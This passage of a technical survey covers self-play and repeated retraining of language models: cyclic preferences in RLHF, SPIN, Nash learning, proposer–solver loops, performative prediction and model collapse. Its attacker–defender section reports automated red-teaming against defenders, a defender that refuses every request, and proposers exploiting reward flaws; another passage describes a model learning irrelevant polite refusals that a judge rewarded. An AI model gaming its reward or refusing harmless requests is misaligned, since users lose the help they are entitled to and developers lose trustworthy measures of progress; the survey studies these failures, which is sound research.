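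The standard approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), avoids the game by assuming that a single score can rank the answers, which makes preferences transitive and rules out cycles. Developers fit a reward *r*(*y*) to the comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, in which P(*y* ≻ *y*′) = 1/(1 + e^(*r*(*y*′) − *r*(*y*))). They then train the policy to earn a high reward.

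A single score for each answer cannot represent majority preferences that form a cycle. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) illustrates this with three answers and three groups of judges.

| Share of judges | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | A | B | C |
| 1/3 | B | C | A |
| 1/3 | C | A | B |

Each judge ranks answers A, B and C consistently, but two of the three groups of judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model fitted only to comparisons of A with B and B with C ranks A first. Leaving out a different pair would put B or C first.

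A learner that trains only to beat its latest version moves from A to C, then to B, then back to A. Each version wins two thirds of its comparisons with the one before, but the fourth is identical to the first. The only equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time, and no policy wins more than half of its comparisons against it. If the groups make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the judges instead of a third each, the equilibrium is 50% A, 20% B and 30% C. Each answer's share depends on the winning margin between the other two, as in weighted rock-paper-scissors.

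Social choice theorists call an equilibrium policy of this kind a maximal lottery. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), it puts all its probability on one answer if a majority prefers that answer to each of the others, so it mixes answers only when no such answer exists.

Training can fail to find an answer even if it beats every other. Suppose a fourth answer, D, beats each of A, B and C 55% of the time. D is the equilibrium, but the best response to A is still C, which wins 67% of the time. The learner that responds only to its latest version therefore keeps rotating through A, C and B and never tries D. A learner that responds to the average of its past versions would find D, because D wins 55% of the time against an equal mixture of A, B and C, while each of those three wins only half the time.

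### How often real preferences are cyclic

Researchers often cite cyclic preferences as a reason to treat preference training as a game, but there is little direct evidence of how common they are. Pásztor and colleagues found cycles among the answers to 57% of their test prompts. They had five models vote on the answers instead of people. They trained the models on human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and counted simpler and shorter answers as better. On held-out data, the models picked the answer with the better human rating only 59% to 78% of the time, so some of the cycles probably come from the models' errors. Most of the prompts with cycles had fewer than ten cycles, although each prompt's 20 answers form 1,140 groups of three in which one could appear.

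*Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The voters were metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length, and the rankings were of models instead of answers. Both results suggest that cycles arise easily when a judge combines several criteria, but they are weaker evidence about majority votes among people.

In human data, by contrast, an apparent cycle may be noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, and finds that the typical annotator routinely treats similar prompts inconsistently. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset, treats cycles as local inconsistencies and near ties. Its developers correct labels that contradict a trusted reward model, or give them less weight. This removes noise but would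 also remove genuine cycles.

Another way to estimate the importance of cycles is to measure how much a preference model improves when it can represent them. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a cyclic part to an ordinary reward model, following Balduzzi and colleagues' decomposition of games. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, this improved one small model's result by 1.23%. The gain is modest, but the benchmark mostly tests whether a model can pick out a known best answer, which a simple ranking can also do.

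### Self-play fine-tuning

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Zixiang Chen and others introduced in 2024, needs no judge because the human answer always counts as the winner. For each prompt, the training data contains a human answer *y*, and the latest version of the model, *π*ₜ, writes another answer *y*′. Training then looks for a policy *π* that makes this gap large:

log [*π*(*y*)/*π*ₜ(*y*)] − log [*π*(*y*′)/*π*ₜ(*y*′)]

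The usual loss is logistic, so the reward for widening the gap shrinks as the gap grows. The trained model becomes the next version and writes new losing answers, while the human answers stay the same. SPIN's memory therefore holds only the latest version, which is also the anchor because the gap measures changes relative to it.

The fixed point is the distribution of the human data. If *π*ₜ already matches it, *y* and *y*′ come from the same distribution, so the gap averages zero for any *π*. Because the logistic loss is convex, any spread of gaps around zero raises the average loss, so the best choice is to leave the policy unchanged. Cyclic preferences play no part because the target is fixed, but the method only imitates the human answers.

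SPIN can be unstable. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared SPIN with their own method by training Mistral-7B, a small open model, for five rounds with each. Their method trains the model to classify each answer separately as human-written or machine-written. The table shows the average score on ten benchmarks and the score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Round | SPIN, average | SPACE, average | SPIN, GSM8K | SPACE, GSM8K |
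|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.4 | 48.4 | 37.7 | 37.7 |
| 1 | 48.5 | 50.2 | 38.3 | 41.3 |
| 2 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 32.9 | 45.4 |
| 3 | 49.3 | 51.8 | 40.3 | 45.6 |
| 4 | 48.6 | 52.0 | 34.9 | 45.8 |
| 5 | 48.6 | 52.4 | 34.7 | 46.0 |

SPIN's average score peaks in the third round and then falls. SPACE keeps improving, although three quarters of its gain comes in the first two rounds. Fresh answers from the latest version contribute to this improvement. When Wang and colleagues kept using the first round's answers and trained for longer, scores levelled off below those of the second round.

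Wang and colleagues' explanation is that SPIN's training signal vanishes as the model's answers approach the human ones. This is strictly true only when the two answers are identical, because the gap between their probabilities is then zero for every policy and the loss cannot distinguish one policy from another. When only the distributions match, the loss still favours the current policy, but only weakly, and training uses a finite sample. They also found that SPIN lowered the probability of the human answers during training. The gap still widened because the probability of the model's own answers fell faster. SPACE avoids this drop by directly rewarding a higher probability for the human answers.

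Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, saw the training signal vanish in a different way. SPIN's gradients started near 10,000 and fell to about 0.0001, while the log ratios grew very large. The logistic loss is almost flat when the gap between the log ratios is large, so training may stall because the two kinds of answer have become too easy to tell apart. Their own method keeps the ratios within bounds by pushing them towards fixed targets. Over three rounds and five random seeds, both this method and SPIN mostly continued to improve.

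### Nash learning and self-play preference optimisation

In Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and others proposed in 2023, the model tries to win the preference game itself. Each player maximises its win rate minus a penalty *β* KL(*π*, *ρ*) for moving away from a reference policy *ρ*, normally the model before preference training. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, state the condition for the resulting equilibrium, which is unique:

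*π*(*y*) ∝ *ρ*(*y*) exp(P(*y* ≻ *π*)/*β*)

The next table solves this equation for the three equal groups of judges, with a reference policy that strongly favours A.

| Policy | A | B | C | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80% | 10% | 10% | 62% |
| Equilibrium with *β* = 0.1 | 63% | 7% | 30% | 59% |
| Equilibrium with *β* = 0.01 | 34% | 29% | 37% | 51% |
| Equilibrium without an anchor | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |

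With a strong anchor, training settles on a policy that still reflects the habits of the original model more than the judges' preferences.

Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and others proposed for this game, trains the current policy against a blend of its latest version and the reference policy, which serves as a fixed anchor. It therefore keeps only those two policies in memory. For policies stored as tables of probabilities, the current policy converges exponentially fast to the anchored equilibrium.

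Pásztor and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters in this way, using their five-attribute judge. Its answers beat the original model's in 72% of the judge's comparisons. Win rates were 86% on brevity and 76% on simplicity, but only about 64% on correctness and helpfulness. They suspect the choice of opponents caused this gap. Once the policy beats the reference on every attribute, the remaining pressure to improve comes from comparisons with its own latest version, and shorter, simpler answers may be the easiest way to win those.

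Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), which Wu and others proposed in 2024, has no fixed anchor. The model answers each prompt several times, the judge estimates how often each answer beats the others, and training aims for

*π*ₜ₊₁(*y*) ∝ *π*ₜ(*y*) exp(*η*P(*y* ≻ *π*ₜ))

This is the multiplicative weights algorithm. The only stored opponent is the latest version, but the policy's log-probabilities add up the win rates from all earlier rounds. The anchor is also the latest version, so it moves every round and limits only the size of each step.

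The average of SPPO's versions approaches equilibrium, but with cyclic preferences the current policy spirals outwards. In the example with three equal groups and *η* = 1, a policy near the equilibrium takes about 65 rounds to complete a lap, and its distance from equilibrium doubles about every 150 rounds. With *η* = 10, a lap takes about eight rounds. A developer might not notice the spiral, because a run of three rounds would stop well before the policy completed a lap.

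Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) penalises distance from both the latest version of the model and a fixed reference model. Optimistic updates, which count the latest payoffs twice, can remove the spiral without a fixed reference.

### What the convergence guarantees cover

Chen and colleagues proved in 2025 that optimistic multiplicative weights converges exponentially when some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. Language models don't meet this condition, because they can produce gibberish. An answer that loses to every other answer has zero probability in any equilibrium, so even one such string violates the condition. The theorem might describe a later stage of training in which only competitive answers remain. Even then, halving the smallest equilibrium probability can multiply the bound on the time before fast convergence begins by 64.

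The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the win rate of every answer, but a real learner must sample answers and have the judge compare them. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that this can take exponentially many samples. INPO compares only answers that its own policy generates, so it is unlikely to discover an answer that would beat the current policy if the reference almost never produces one.

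In their worst-case example, INPO has at least a 50% chance of staying far from equilibrium throughout training if it uses fewer than e^(1/(4*β*))/8 samples. This threshold is harmless at *β* = 0.1, where it is less than two samples, but it rises to about nine billion at *β* = 0.01. The best setting in Pásztor and colleagues' experiments was even lower, at 0.001, although they did not use INPO. A developer could easily mistake this failure for convergence, because the policy stops improving and nothing it samples can beat it. To prevent this, Nan and colleagues train an additional policy to look for opponents in parts of the game that the learner has rarely sampled.

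Li and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of self-play methods that includes an idealised form of SPIN, the duality gap after *K* rounds is at most a constant divided by √*K*. The bound applies only to the average of all versions, and they acknowledge that developers evaluate and use the last one. It is also weak over a typical run, falling by only 29% between three rounds and six.

All these results concern games between two policies. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study games with more than two, because they want a model that offers each user *k* answers to choose from. If 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, the two-player equilibrium always gives the majority's answer. Offering two samples from that policy doesn't help the minority, because both samples are the same. If the policy instead chose between the answers at random, at least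 87% of users would find their favourite among two samples or be indifferent to the alternative on offer.

Cai and Zheng show that a symmetric equilibrium of a game with *k* + 1 players gives a policy from which *k* samples satisfy users at least *k*/(*k* + 1) of the time against any single competing answer, which is the best possible guarantee. They also prove that self-play converges in these games, and that the current policy converges in a variant that reduces to two-player zero-sum play. The proofs rely on the special structure of the games. No general guarantee of convergence exists for three or more competing policies. In Jordan's game, for example, three players with two actions each can cycle forever.

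Pásztor and colleagues have the two players move in turn: a leader answers the prompt, then a follower sees the answer and tries to improve on it. With three equal groups of judges, the follower replies to A with C, to C with B and to B with A, so a user who asks for two revisions sees all three answers. Three independent draws from the equilibrium mixture would include the user's favourite 70% of the time. In their experiments, the judge preferred the follower's answer to the leader's in 60.5% of comparisons. Their convergence guarantee covered only the average policies, but *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) proves that both current policies converge exponentially fast under a related algorithm. That proof also applies to tables of probabilities instead of neural networks.

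### A proposer and a solver

In areas such as mathematics and programming, a model can also generate its own training problems. A proposer writes a problem, a solver attempts it several times, and an external checker, such as a program that runs code or verifies proofs, marks each attempt. The same model often acts as both proposer and solver. The solver earns a reward for correct answers, while the proposer typically earns one for problems of suitable difficulty.

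Task difficulty matters because the solver learns from differences between its attempts at the same task. With eight attempts per task, a solver that succeeds 95% of the time gets all eight right on two thirds of tasks and learns nothing from them. If it succeeds half the time, its attempts all succeed or all fail on fewer than 1% of tasks.

This game is not generally zero-sum, since both roles can do well on a task that the solver sometimes solves. The convergence theorems for preference games therefore don't apply, and most of the evidence comes from experiments that remove one part of the training loop.

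If the proposer stops learning, progress soon ends. In *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains models to answer questions by searching for information, a solver with a fixed proposer quickly reached a reward of about 0.9, but its scores on two outside test sets rose at first and then fell. When both roles trained, the solver's reward dipped because the proposer wrote harder tasks, yet its outside scores were better. The solver's reward is thus a poor measure of progress, as is the win rate against the latest opponent in games. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) also reports that performance dropped across models and benchmarks with a frozen proposer.

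Keeping past tasks can help a model as much as training it to propose new ones. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes a 15-round loop in which a model writes mathematical optimisation problems as the proposer and solves them as the solver. The loop stores past tasks in a buffer and gives hard ones the largest share of the solver's training. Average accuracy on outside tests was 81.6% with the full method, 75.1% without proposer training and 72.9% without the buffer.

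Attempts to improve the proposer's reward have had mixed results. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) examines Absolute Zero, a proposer–solver method, with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Rewarding the proposer for tasks that the solver gets right half the time slightly reduced accuracy. A task can have the right difficulty and still not help the solver improve, so *CompassPlay* (2026) bases the reward on how a new task would change the solver's parameters. The reward is higher the closer that change is in direction to the change that trusted reference tasks would make.

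### An attacker and a defender

Safety training can use a similar loop, in which an attacker tries to get harmful answers from a defender and a classifier judges whether the attacker succeeded. *MAGIC* (2026) trains one role while the other stays frozen, then swaps them. Each role therefore trains mainly against the other's latest version, the arrangement most likely to cause forgetting in competitive games.

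The loop can also settle on a defender that refuses every request. Such a defender is useless but can't be exploited, so refusing everything is an equilibrium policy if only the attacker's success counts. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) prevents this by also rewarding the defender for helpful answers to harmless requests. MAGIC trains on an equal mix of harmful and harmless requests for a similar reason.

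Attackers may converge on a few kinds of attack, which *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) studies. A falling attack success rate can therefore mean either that the defender has become more robust or that the attacker has stopped trying anything new. Testing the defender against attacks from outside the training loop helps to distinguish the two.

*GPT-Red* (2026), the largest published effort, is more encouraging. It describes an attacker trained alongside a varied collection of defenders, and calls the training "healthy and stable". The defenders became more robust to attacks they had not trained on. Preliminary experiments used a single defender, and adding more made the attacks more diverse. As in AlphaStar's league, training against varied opponents seems to help more than finding a better response to one of them.

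### Why the gains stop

Cycling is hard to confirm from the usual measurements. SPIN's mathematics scores rise and fall, but a lower score does not mean that the model has returned to an earlier policy. A better test would compare every version with every other under the same judge and look for old versions that beat new ones. Most runs are also too short to reveal a slow cycle. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that tasks in proposer–solver loops without a reliable checker may swing between trivial and too hard, but it describes this as a risk and does not measure it.

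The evidence for loss of variety is stronger. A proposer that samples from its own most likely outputs tends to repeat familiar tasks, and a solver that becomes more certain of its answers explores less. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* identifies this loss of randomness as an unsolved problem in Absolute Zero, and suggests that self-play remains bounded by what the base model could already do. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models became more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but their outputs grew less diverse and they did worse on unfamiliar problems. Tracking only first attempts would have hidden these losses. A related collapse can occur when models train on their own text, even without an opponent.

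In other cases, the problem lies in how tasks or answers are judged. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* also cites one study that attributes the plateau in long runs to proposers exploiting flaws in their reward, and another that found the filter for new tasks affects stability more than the reward design does. As an extreme test, *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* gave the solver random rewards, and the solver's average accuracy on mathematics fell almost to zero.

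A judge can also be consistently wrong. Pásztor and colleagues trained one model with ordinary reinforcement learning on the average of their five attribute scores. It learned to give the same polite refusal to discuss politics, but their judge preferred it to the original model in 59% of comparisons. The trained model won easily on brevity and simplicity, but only 39% of the time on correctness and 32% on helpfulness. Changing the opponents or the anchor would not fix this, because the judge would still rate an irrelevant refusal above the original model's answers.

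## Retraining on data that the previous model has changed

A deployed prediction system can change the data its successor learns from, even without an opponent or a judge. If a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then trains its next model on the resulting loans. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative because they influence the outcomes they predict. Training a language model on text that earlier models wrote creates a similar loop.

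### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the distribution of new data depends only on the deployed model, and write *D*(*θ*) for the distribution that results when a developer deploys a model with parameters *θ*. In repeated retraining, the developer deploys *θ*ₜ, collects data from *D*(*θ*ₜ), and chooses as *θ*ₜ₊₁ the parameters with the lowest average loss on those data.

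A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. A stable model is a best response to its own data, much as an equilibrium policy in a symmetric game is a best response to itself. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate is scored on the data that candidate would produce. Retraining does not search for an optimal model, because each round treats the latest data as fixed.

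Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin that responds to forecasts. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% when the forecast is 50%, and rises by 0.2 points for each point added to the forecast. The stable forecast is 75%, because the true chance of heads is then also 75%. The optimal forecast is about 83%, although the true chance is then only 77%. The higher forecast makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict, which lowers the expected squared error from 0.188 to 0.183. A developer who started with the optimal forecast and kept retraining would drift down to 75%.

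Stable and optimal models are close when the feedback is weak and the loss is strongly curved. Without such conditions, they can be far apart. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite worst-case examples in which the stable model has the highest loss of any model.

### Why weak feedback converges

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three quantities:

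- **Sensitivity, *ε*.** Moving the parameters by a distance *d* moves the data distribution by at most *εd*. The distance between distributions is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other.
- **Smoothness, *β*.** Moving a data point by some distance changes the slope of the loss by at most *β* times that distance.
- **Strong convexity, *γ*.** The slope of the loss rises by at least *γ* for each unit of distance from its minimum.

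If *ε* is below *γ*/*β*, repeated retraining converges from any starting point to a unique stable model. The argument starts with two deployed models a distance *d* apart.

1. Their data distributions differ by at most *εd*.
2. The best model for the first distribution has zero slope there, so its slope on the second distribution is at most *βεd*.
3. That slope grows by at least *γ* per unit of distance from the second distribution's best model, so the two best models are at most *βεd*/*γ* apart.

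Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If this ratio is 1/2, ten rounds bring the model about a thousand times closer to the stable one.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is dropped. In one example, the loss is linear in a parameter between −1 and 1, so one of the two ends is always a best reply. The parameter then jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however weak the feedback, even though 0 is stable.

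### One prediction that moves its own target

In the simplest case, the model predicts a single number. Deploying the prediction *θ* produces data with mean *m* + *eθ*, and the developer sets the next prediction to the mean of the data. The fixed point is *m*/(1 − *e*), and each retraining on the latest data multiplies the gap between the prediction and the fixed point by *e*. Retraining converges when *e* is between −1 and 1, which matches the theorem because *β* = *γ* for squared error. When *e* is −1, the prediction alternates between two values forever, and when *e* is −2, the gap doubles and changes sign every round.

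Suppose a road has a 30-minute delay when a navigation app predicts none, and each predicted minute diverts enough drivers to cut the delay by two minutes. Then *m* = 30, *e* = −2, and the fixed point is 10. A developer who starts at 11 and retrains on only the latest data predicts 8, 14, 2 and 26. If the developer averages all past data instead, the predictions are 8, 11 and 10, and they stay at 10.

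The next table compares the two methods for a gap that starts at 1.

| Feedback *e* | Gap after 10 retrainings, latest data | Gap after 10 retrainings, all past data |
|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 9,537 | 0.0005 |
| −2 | 1,024 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| 1.5 | 58 | 3.7 |

Averaging works like a shrinking step size, as in fictitious play. After *t* rounds of data, the new prediction moves only 1/*t* of the way from the old one toward the latest mean, which multiplies the gap by 1 − (1 − *e*)/*t*. For every *e* below 1, the latest mean lies in the direction of the fixed point. When *e* is below −1, it lies too far past the fixed point, so a full step overshoots but a small enough step does not. When *e* is above 1, the latest mean lies on the same side of the fixed point as the prediction but further away, so every step increases the gap and smaller steps only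 slow its growth. When *e* is exactly 1, there is no fixed point unless *m* is zero.

Averaging converges more slowly than retraining on the latest data when feedback is mildly positive. With *e* = 0.5, averaging shrinks the gap only like 1/√*t*, whereas retraining halves it every round. A fixed partial step can do better than either. With *e* = −2, moving a third of the way to the latest mean reaches the fixed point in one round.

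Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) study the use of old data in more general problems in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*. In a setting close to that of Perdomo and colleagues, they prove that training on the average of the last two datasets converges even when feedback is up to about 15% stronger than the limit for training on the latest dataset alone. They also show that, in the worst case, no combination of past datasets can reduce the factor *εβ*/*γ* by more than half. Their worst-case problem has self-reinforcing feedback, which explains why the gain is much smaller than in the road example.

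### Taming self-reinforcement

A penalty on large predictions can stop the runaway growth that averaging does not. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, adds *δ* times the squared prediction to the loss, which changes the update to (*m* + *eθ*)/(1 + *δ*). Retraining then converges whenever *e* is between −(1 + *δ*) and 1 + *δ*. With *e* = 1.5 and *δ* = 1, the predictions settle at 2*m*, which is half the data mean there, 4*m*. They can still rank items correctly if *m* is the quality of an item and *e* is the same for all items.

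Hardt concludes that retraining eventually finds item quality even if a platform's own ranking drives 90% of clicks. This conclusion depends on feedback being equally strong for every item. If a video of quality 1 has feedback of 0.8 and one of quality 2 has feedback of 0.5, unpenalised predictions settle at 5 and 4, so the worse video ranks first. Hardt's formulas allow feedback to differ between items and show that stable predictions need not be proportional to quality.

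Developers can also estimate the feedback instead of retraining repeatedly. Each change in the prediction is *e* times the previous one, so in the road example the first two changes, −3 and +6, give *e* = −2. The developer can then calculate *m* and set the prediction to 10. The estimate is less reliable when the data are noisy or the feedback changes over time.

Data that do not react to the model also stabilize retraining. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if only a fraction of the data responds, the contraction factor is multiplied by that fraction. If 40% of drivers' data reacted with *e* = −2 and the rest did not react, the overall feedback would be −0.8 and ordinary retraining would converge.

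### When no single model is stable

Some environments have no stable model. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most 1/2 and 0 if it is higher. If the model is retrained on only the latest outcome, its prediction alternates between 0 and 1. If it starts at 0 and is retrained on all past outcomes, its next predictions are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, which approach 1/2. But 1/2 is not stable, because deploying it produces the outcome 1.

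A mixture of the past versions, however, is nearly stable. If the developer draws a version at random for each case, about half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, and no single prediction has a noticeably lower loss on the pooled data. Farina and Perdomo prove that if the training method has no regret and losses are bounded, the mixture of all versions becomes stable no matter how the data respond to the models. This is because stability and regret both compare the mixture's loss with that of the best single model on the same data.

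Training on all past data is follow-the-leader, which can have large regret in games with linear payoffs. With a strongly convex loss, each new model stays close to the last as data accumulate, so the average regret after *T* rounds is only of order (ln *T*)/*T*. However, a stable model is not necessarily a good one. If *e* and *m* are positive and *e* is above 1, predictions confined to a fixed range of positive numbers move to the upper end of that range, which is stable.

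A second paper by Farina and Perdomo, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), reduces the number of models that a developer has to deploy. For convex losses with *d* parameters, their method needs roughly *d* ln(1/*ε*) deployments to reach stability within a target error *ε*. If the feedback ratio is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the resulting mixture gives a single stable model. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), finding a single stable model becomes PPAD-hard just above that threshold, which means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game.

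### Several learners sharing the data

Competing prediction systems that would each converge alone can diverge when they retrain together. Suppose several apps predict the same delay and each contributes feedback of −0.3. If they retrain simultaneously, the predictions of three apps converge because the total feedback is −0.9, but those of four apps diverge because the total is −1.2.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, generalise this to learners that affect one another unequally. They record how strongly each learner affects every other in a matrix, and prove that retraining converges if the matrix's spectral radius, the long-run factor by which it amplifies disturbances, is below 1. In a ring of nine learners that each affect only the next, with strength 0.5, the radius is 0.5, so retraining converges. An earlier condition, based on the overall size of the influences,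 gives 1.5 for the same ring and so does not guarantee convergence. They also construct systems with a radius above 1 in which any learners that rely on local information accumulate losses in proportion to time, at least for a limited period. Other systems with a radius above 1 may still settle.

Learners that take small steps can also become chaotic if their combined influence is large enough. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies learners that use multiplicative weights to divide a total weight of 1 between two features, in a setting where higher predictions lower the outcome. It proves that, for any fixed learning rate, enough total influence produces chaos and cycles of every length. The influence can come from many small learners or a single large one.

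In their simulation, the stable weight on the first feature is 0.7. With a total influence of 14 and a learning rate of 0.05, the weight never settles. Their update formula implies that nearby weights converge to the stable point only for learning rates below about 0.032. The weight's time average still approaches 0.7 because, as in matching pennies, the accumulated scores stay bounded.

Convergence does not guarantee a good result here either. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026), each user picks one of several learners, and only that learner trains on the user's data. The learners converge, but they can specialise so heavily in their own users that they do arbitrarily badly on the whole population.

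### Real systems and neural networks

Most evidence from deployed systems concerns single responses to predictions, not the effects of repeated retraining. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2025 study of Wisconsin public schools, which flag students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. They report that the graduation rate jumps at the cutoff, though the study could not rule out that the system had no effect. They also point to measured responses in medicine and online search, and call the assumption that predictions influence outcomes weakly and smoothly "patently false in practice". Any real jump at a cutoff violates the theorem's sensitivity condition, because a tiny change in a prediction can change the outcome substantially.

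For credit, the evidence comes from simulations. Khorsandi and colleagues used records of real borrowers but generated the borrowers' reactions with a formula. Training on the last two datasets instead of only the latest nearly halved the change in loss that each deployment caused. Adding older datasets helped further, but by less each time.

Neural networks violate the strong convexity assumption. Swapping two hidden units changes a network's parameters but not its predictions, so the loss has many separate minima. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids part of this problem by letting the data depend on the predictions instead of the parameters. The loss then has to be strongly convex only in the prediction, as squared error is. But Khorsandi and colleagues' version of the theorem still assumes that retraining finds the best model every time, and that the average of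 any two available prediction functions is also available. Ordinary training does not guarantee the first condition, and a network of fixed size generally fails the second.

Some weaker guarantees hold without convexity. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes one for smooth losses, in which training reaches a point where the loss has a small slope on the model's own data. Small updates would barely change such a model, but full retraining might still find a different one with a lower loss. The mixture theorem does not rule this out, because its no-regret guarantees are for convex losses.

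## Distilling a model from its own outputs, round after round

In self-distillation, developers train a language model to reproduce its own outputs, which are sometimes written with extra context or filtered first. The trained model then writes the outputs for the next round. This process needs no opponent or reaction from the outside world, and often no judge. SPIN differs because it uses fixed human answers as its target. If the model is its own target, nothing in the loop favours one policy over another, and small copying errors determine which policy it ends up with.

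### Why exact copying changes nothing

Suppose the current model produces outputs with distribution *Q*, and developers train a successor *R* to predict them. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, split the average loss into two parts:

average loss = *H*(*Q*) + KL(*Q*, *R*)

The entropy *H*(*Q*) measures how random the outputs are and does not depend on *R*. The KL term is zero only if *R* equals *Q*, so the best possible successor copies *Q* exactly.

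Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, reach the same conclusion from the training steps. A step on output *y* moves the parameters in the direction that raises log *p*(*y*). Averaged over the model's own outputs, that direction is

Σ *p*(*y*) ∇log *p*(*y*) = Σ ∇*p*(*y*) = ∇ Σ *p*(*y*) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Every distribution is therefore a fixed point, including bad ones, and a model that has strayed slightly has no tendency to return. Self-play in chess or Go is different, as Zenil and colleagues point out, because the rules decide who wins whatever the current policy is.

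### The effect of a finite sample

Suppose a model answers a question with A 30% of the time. Developers sample 100 answers and set the next model's probabilities to the shares they observe. The expected share of A is still 30%, but the actual share typically differs from that by four or five percentage points, and the next round starts from the new share.

One measure of variety is the probability *V* that two answers drawn from the model differ. Each answer from the next model is a copy of one of the 100 sampled answers. With probability 1/100, two answers from the next model copy the same sample and must match. Otherwise they copy two independent draws from the old model, which differ with probability *V*. The next model's expected variety is therefore 0.99*V*, so expected variety falls by 1% per round and halves in about 69 rounds. With 10,000 samples per round, halving takes about 6,900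 rounds.

The process ends with a model that always gives the same answer. The expected share of A never changes, so A has a 30% chance of being that answer, whether or not it is correct. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) gives this as the general result for a loop without real data. Starting from an even split between two answers, the process takes about 139 rounds on average, according to a standard approximation from population genetics. Rare answers tend to disappear first. An answer with a 1% share has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and once absent, it cannot return.

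Training rarely moves a neural network's probabilities all the way to the sampled shares in one round. If it moves them only a fraction *η* of the way, the expected loss of variety per round falls from 1/*N* to *η*²/*N*, where *N* is the number of samples. With *η* = 0.1, the loss is a hundred times smaller, so a short experiment could easily miss it.

### What moves the end point

The next table shows the expected share of the starting variety that remains under each choice of data in this example, if finite sampling is the only source of error.

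| Training data in each round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 samples from the latest model | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| The same, with a 1% chance that each sample is real | 91% | 68% | 66% |
| The same, with a 10% chance that each sample is real | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| 100 samples from the latest model, then 200, 300 and so on | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| All data so far, plus 100 new samples per round | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

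**Real data.** Even a small share of original data in each round pulls the model back toward the original distribution. If that share is *α* and sampling noise is negligible, each round multiplies the model's distance from the original distribution by 1 − *α*. Zenil and colleagues show that the model still converges to that distribution when the share shrinks to zero, provided that the shares add up to infinity. The distance tends to zero with shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but only to half its initial value with 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

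Adding new outputs to the old data, instead of replacing it, makes each new round a smaller share of the total, as in fictitious play. In the example, round *t* removes only 1/(100(*t* + 1)²) of the expected variety, and all the rounds together remove 0.64%. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) proves a similar result for linear models: the squared error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round replaces the data, but stays below a fairly small constant if the data accumulate. If each round uses only the latest model's outputs but draws a larger sample than the last, the error still grows, but more slowly.

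**Filtering.** If a judge keeps some answers more often than others, the answer it favours eventually dominates, whether or not it is correct. If it keeps every A and 90% of the Bs, the odds of A rise by a factor of 1.11 per round, so an even split becomes ten to one after 22 rounds. Sumit and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which an outside verifier brought early gains, but these later levelled off or reversed unless the verifier was perfectly reliable.

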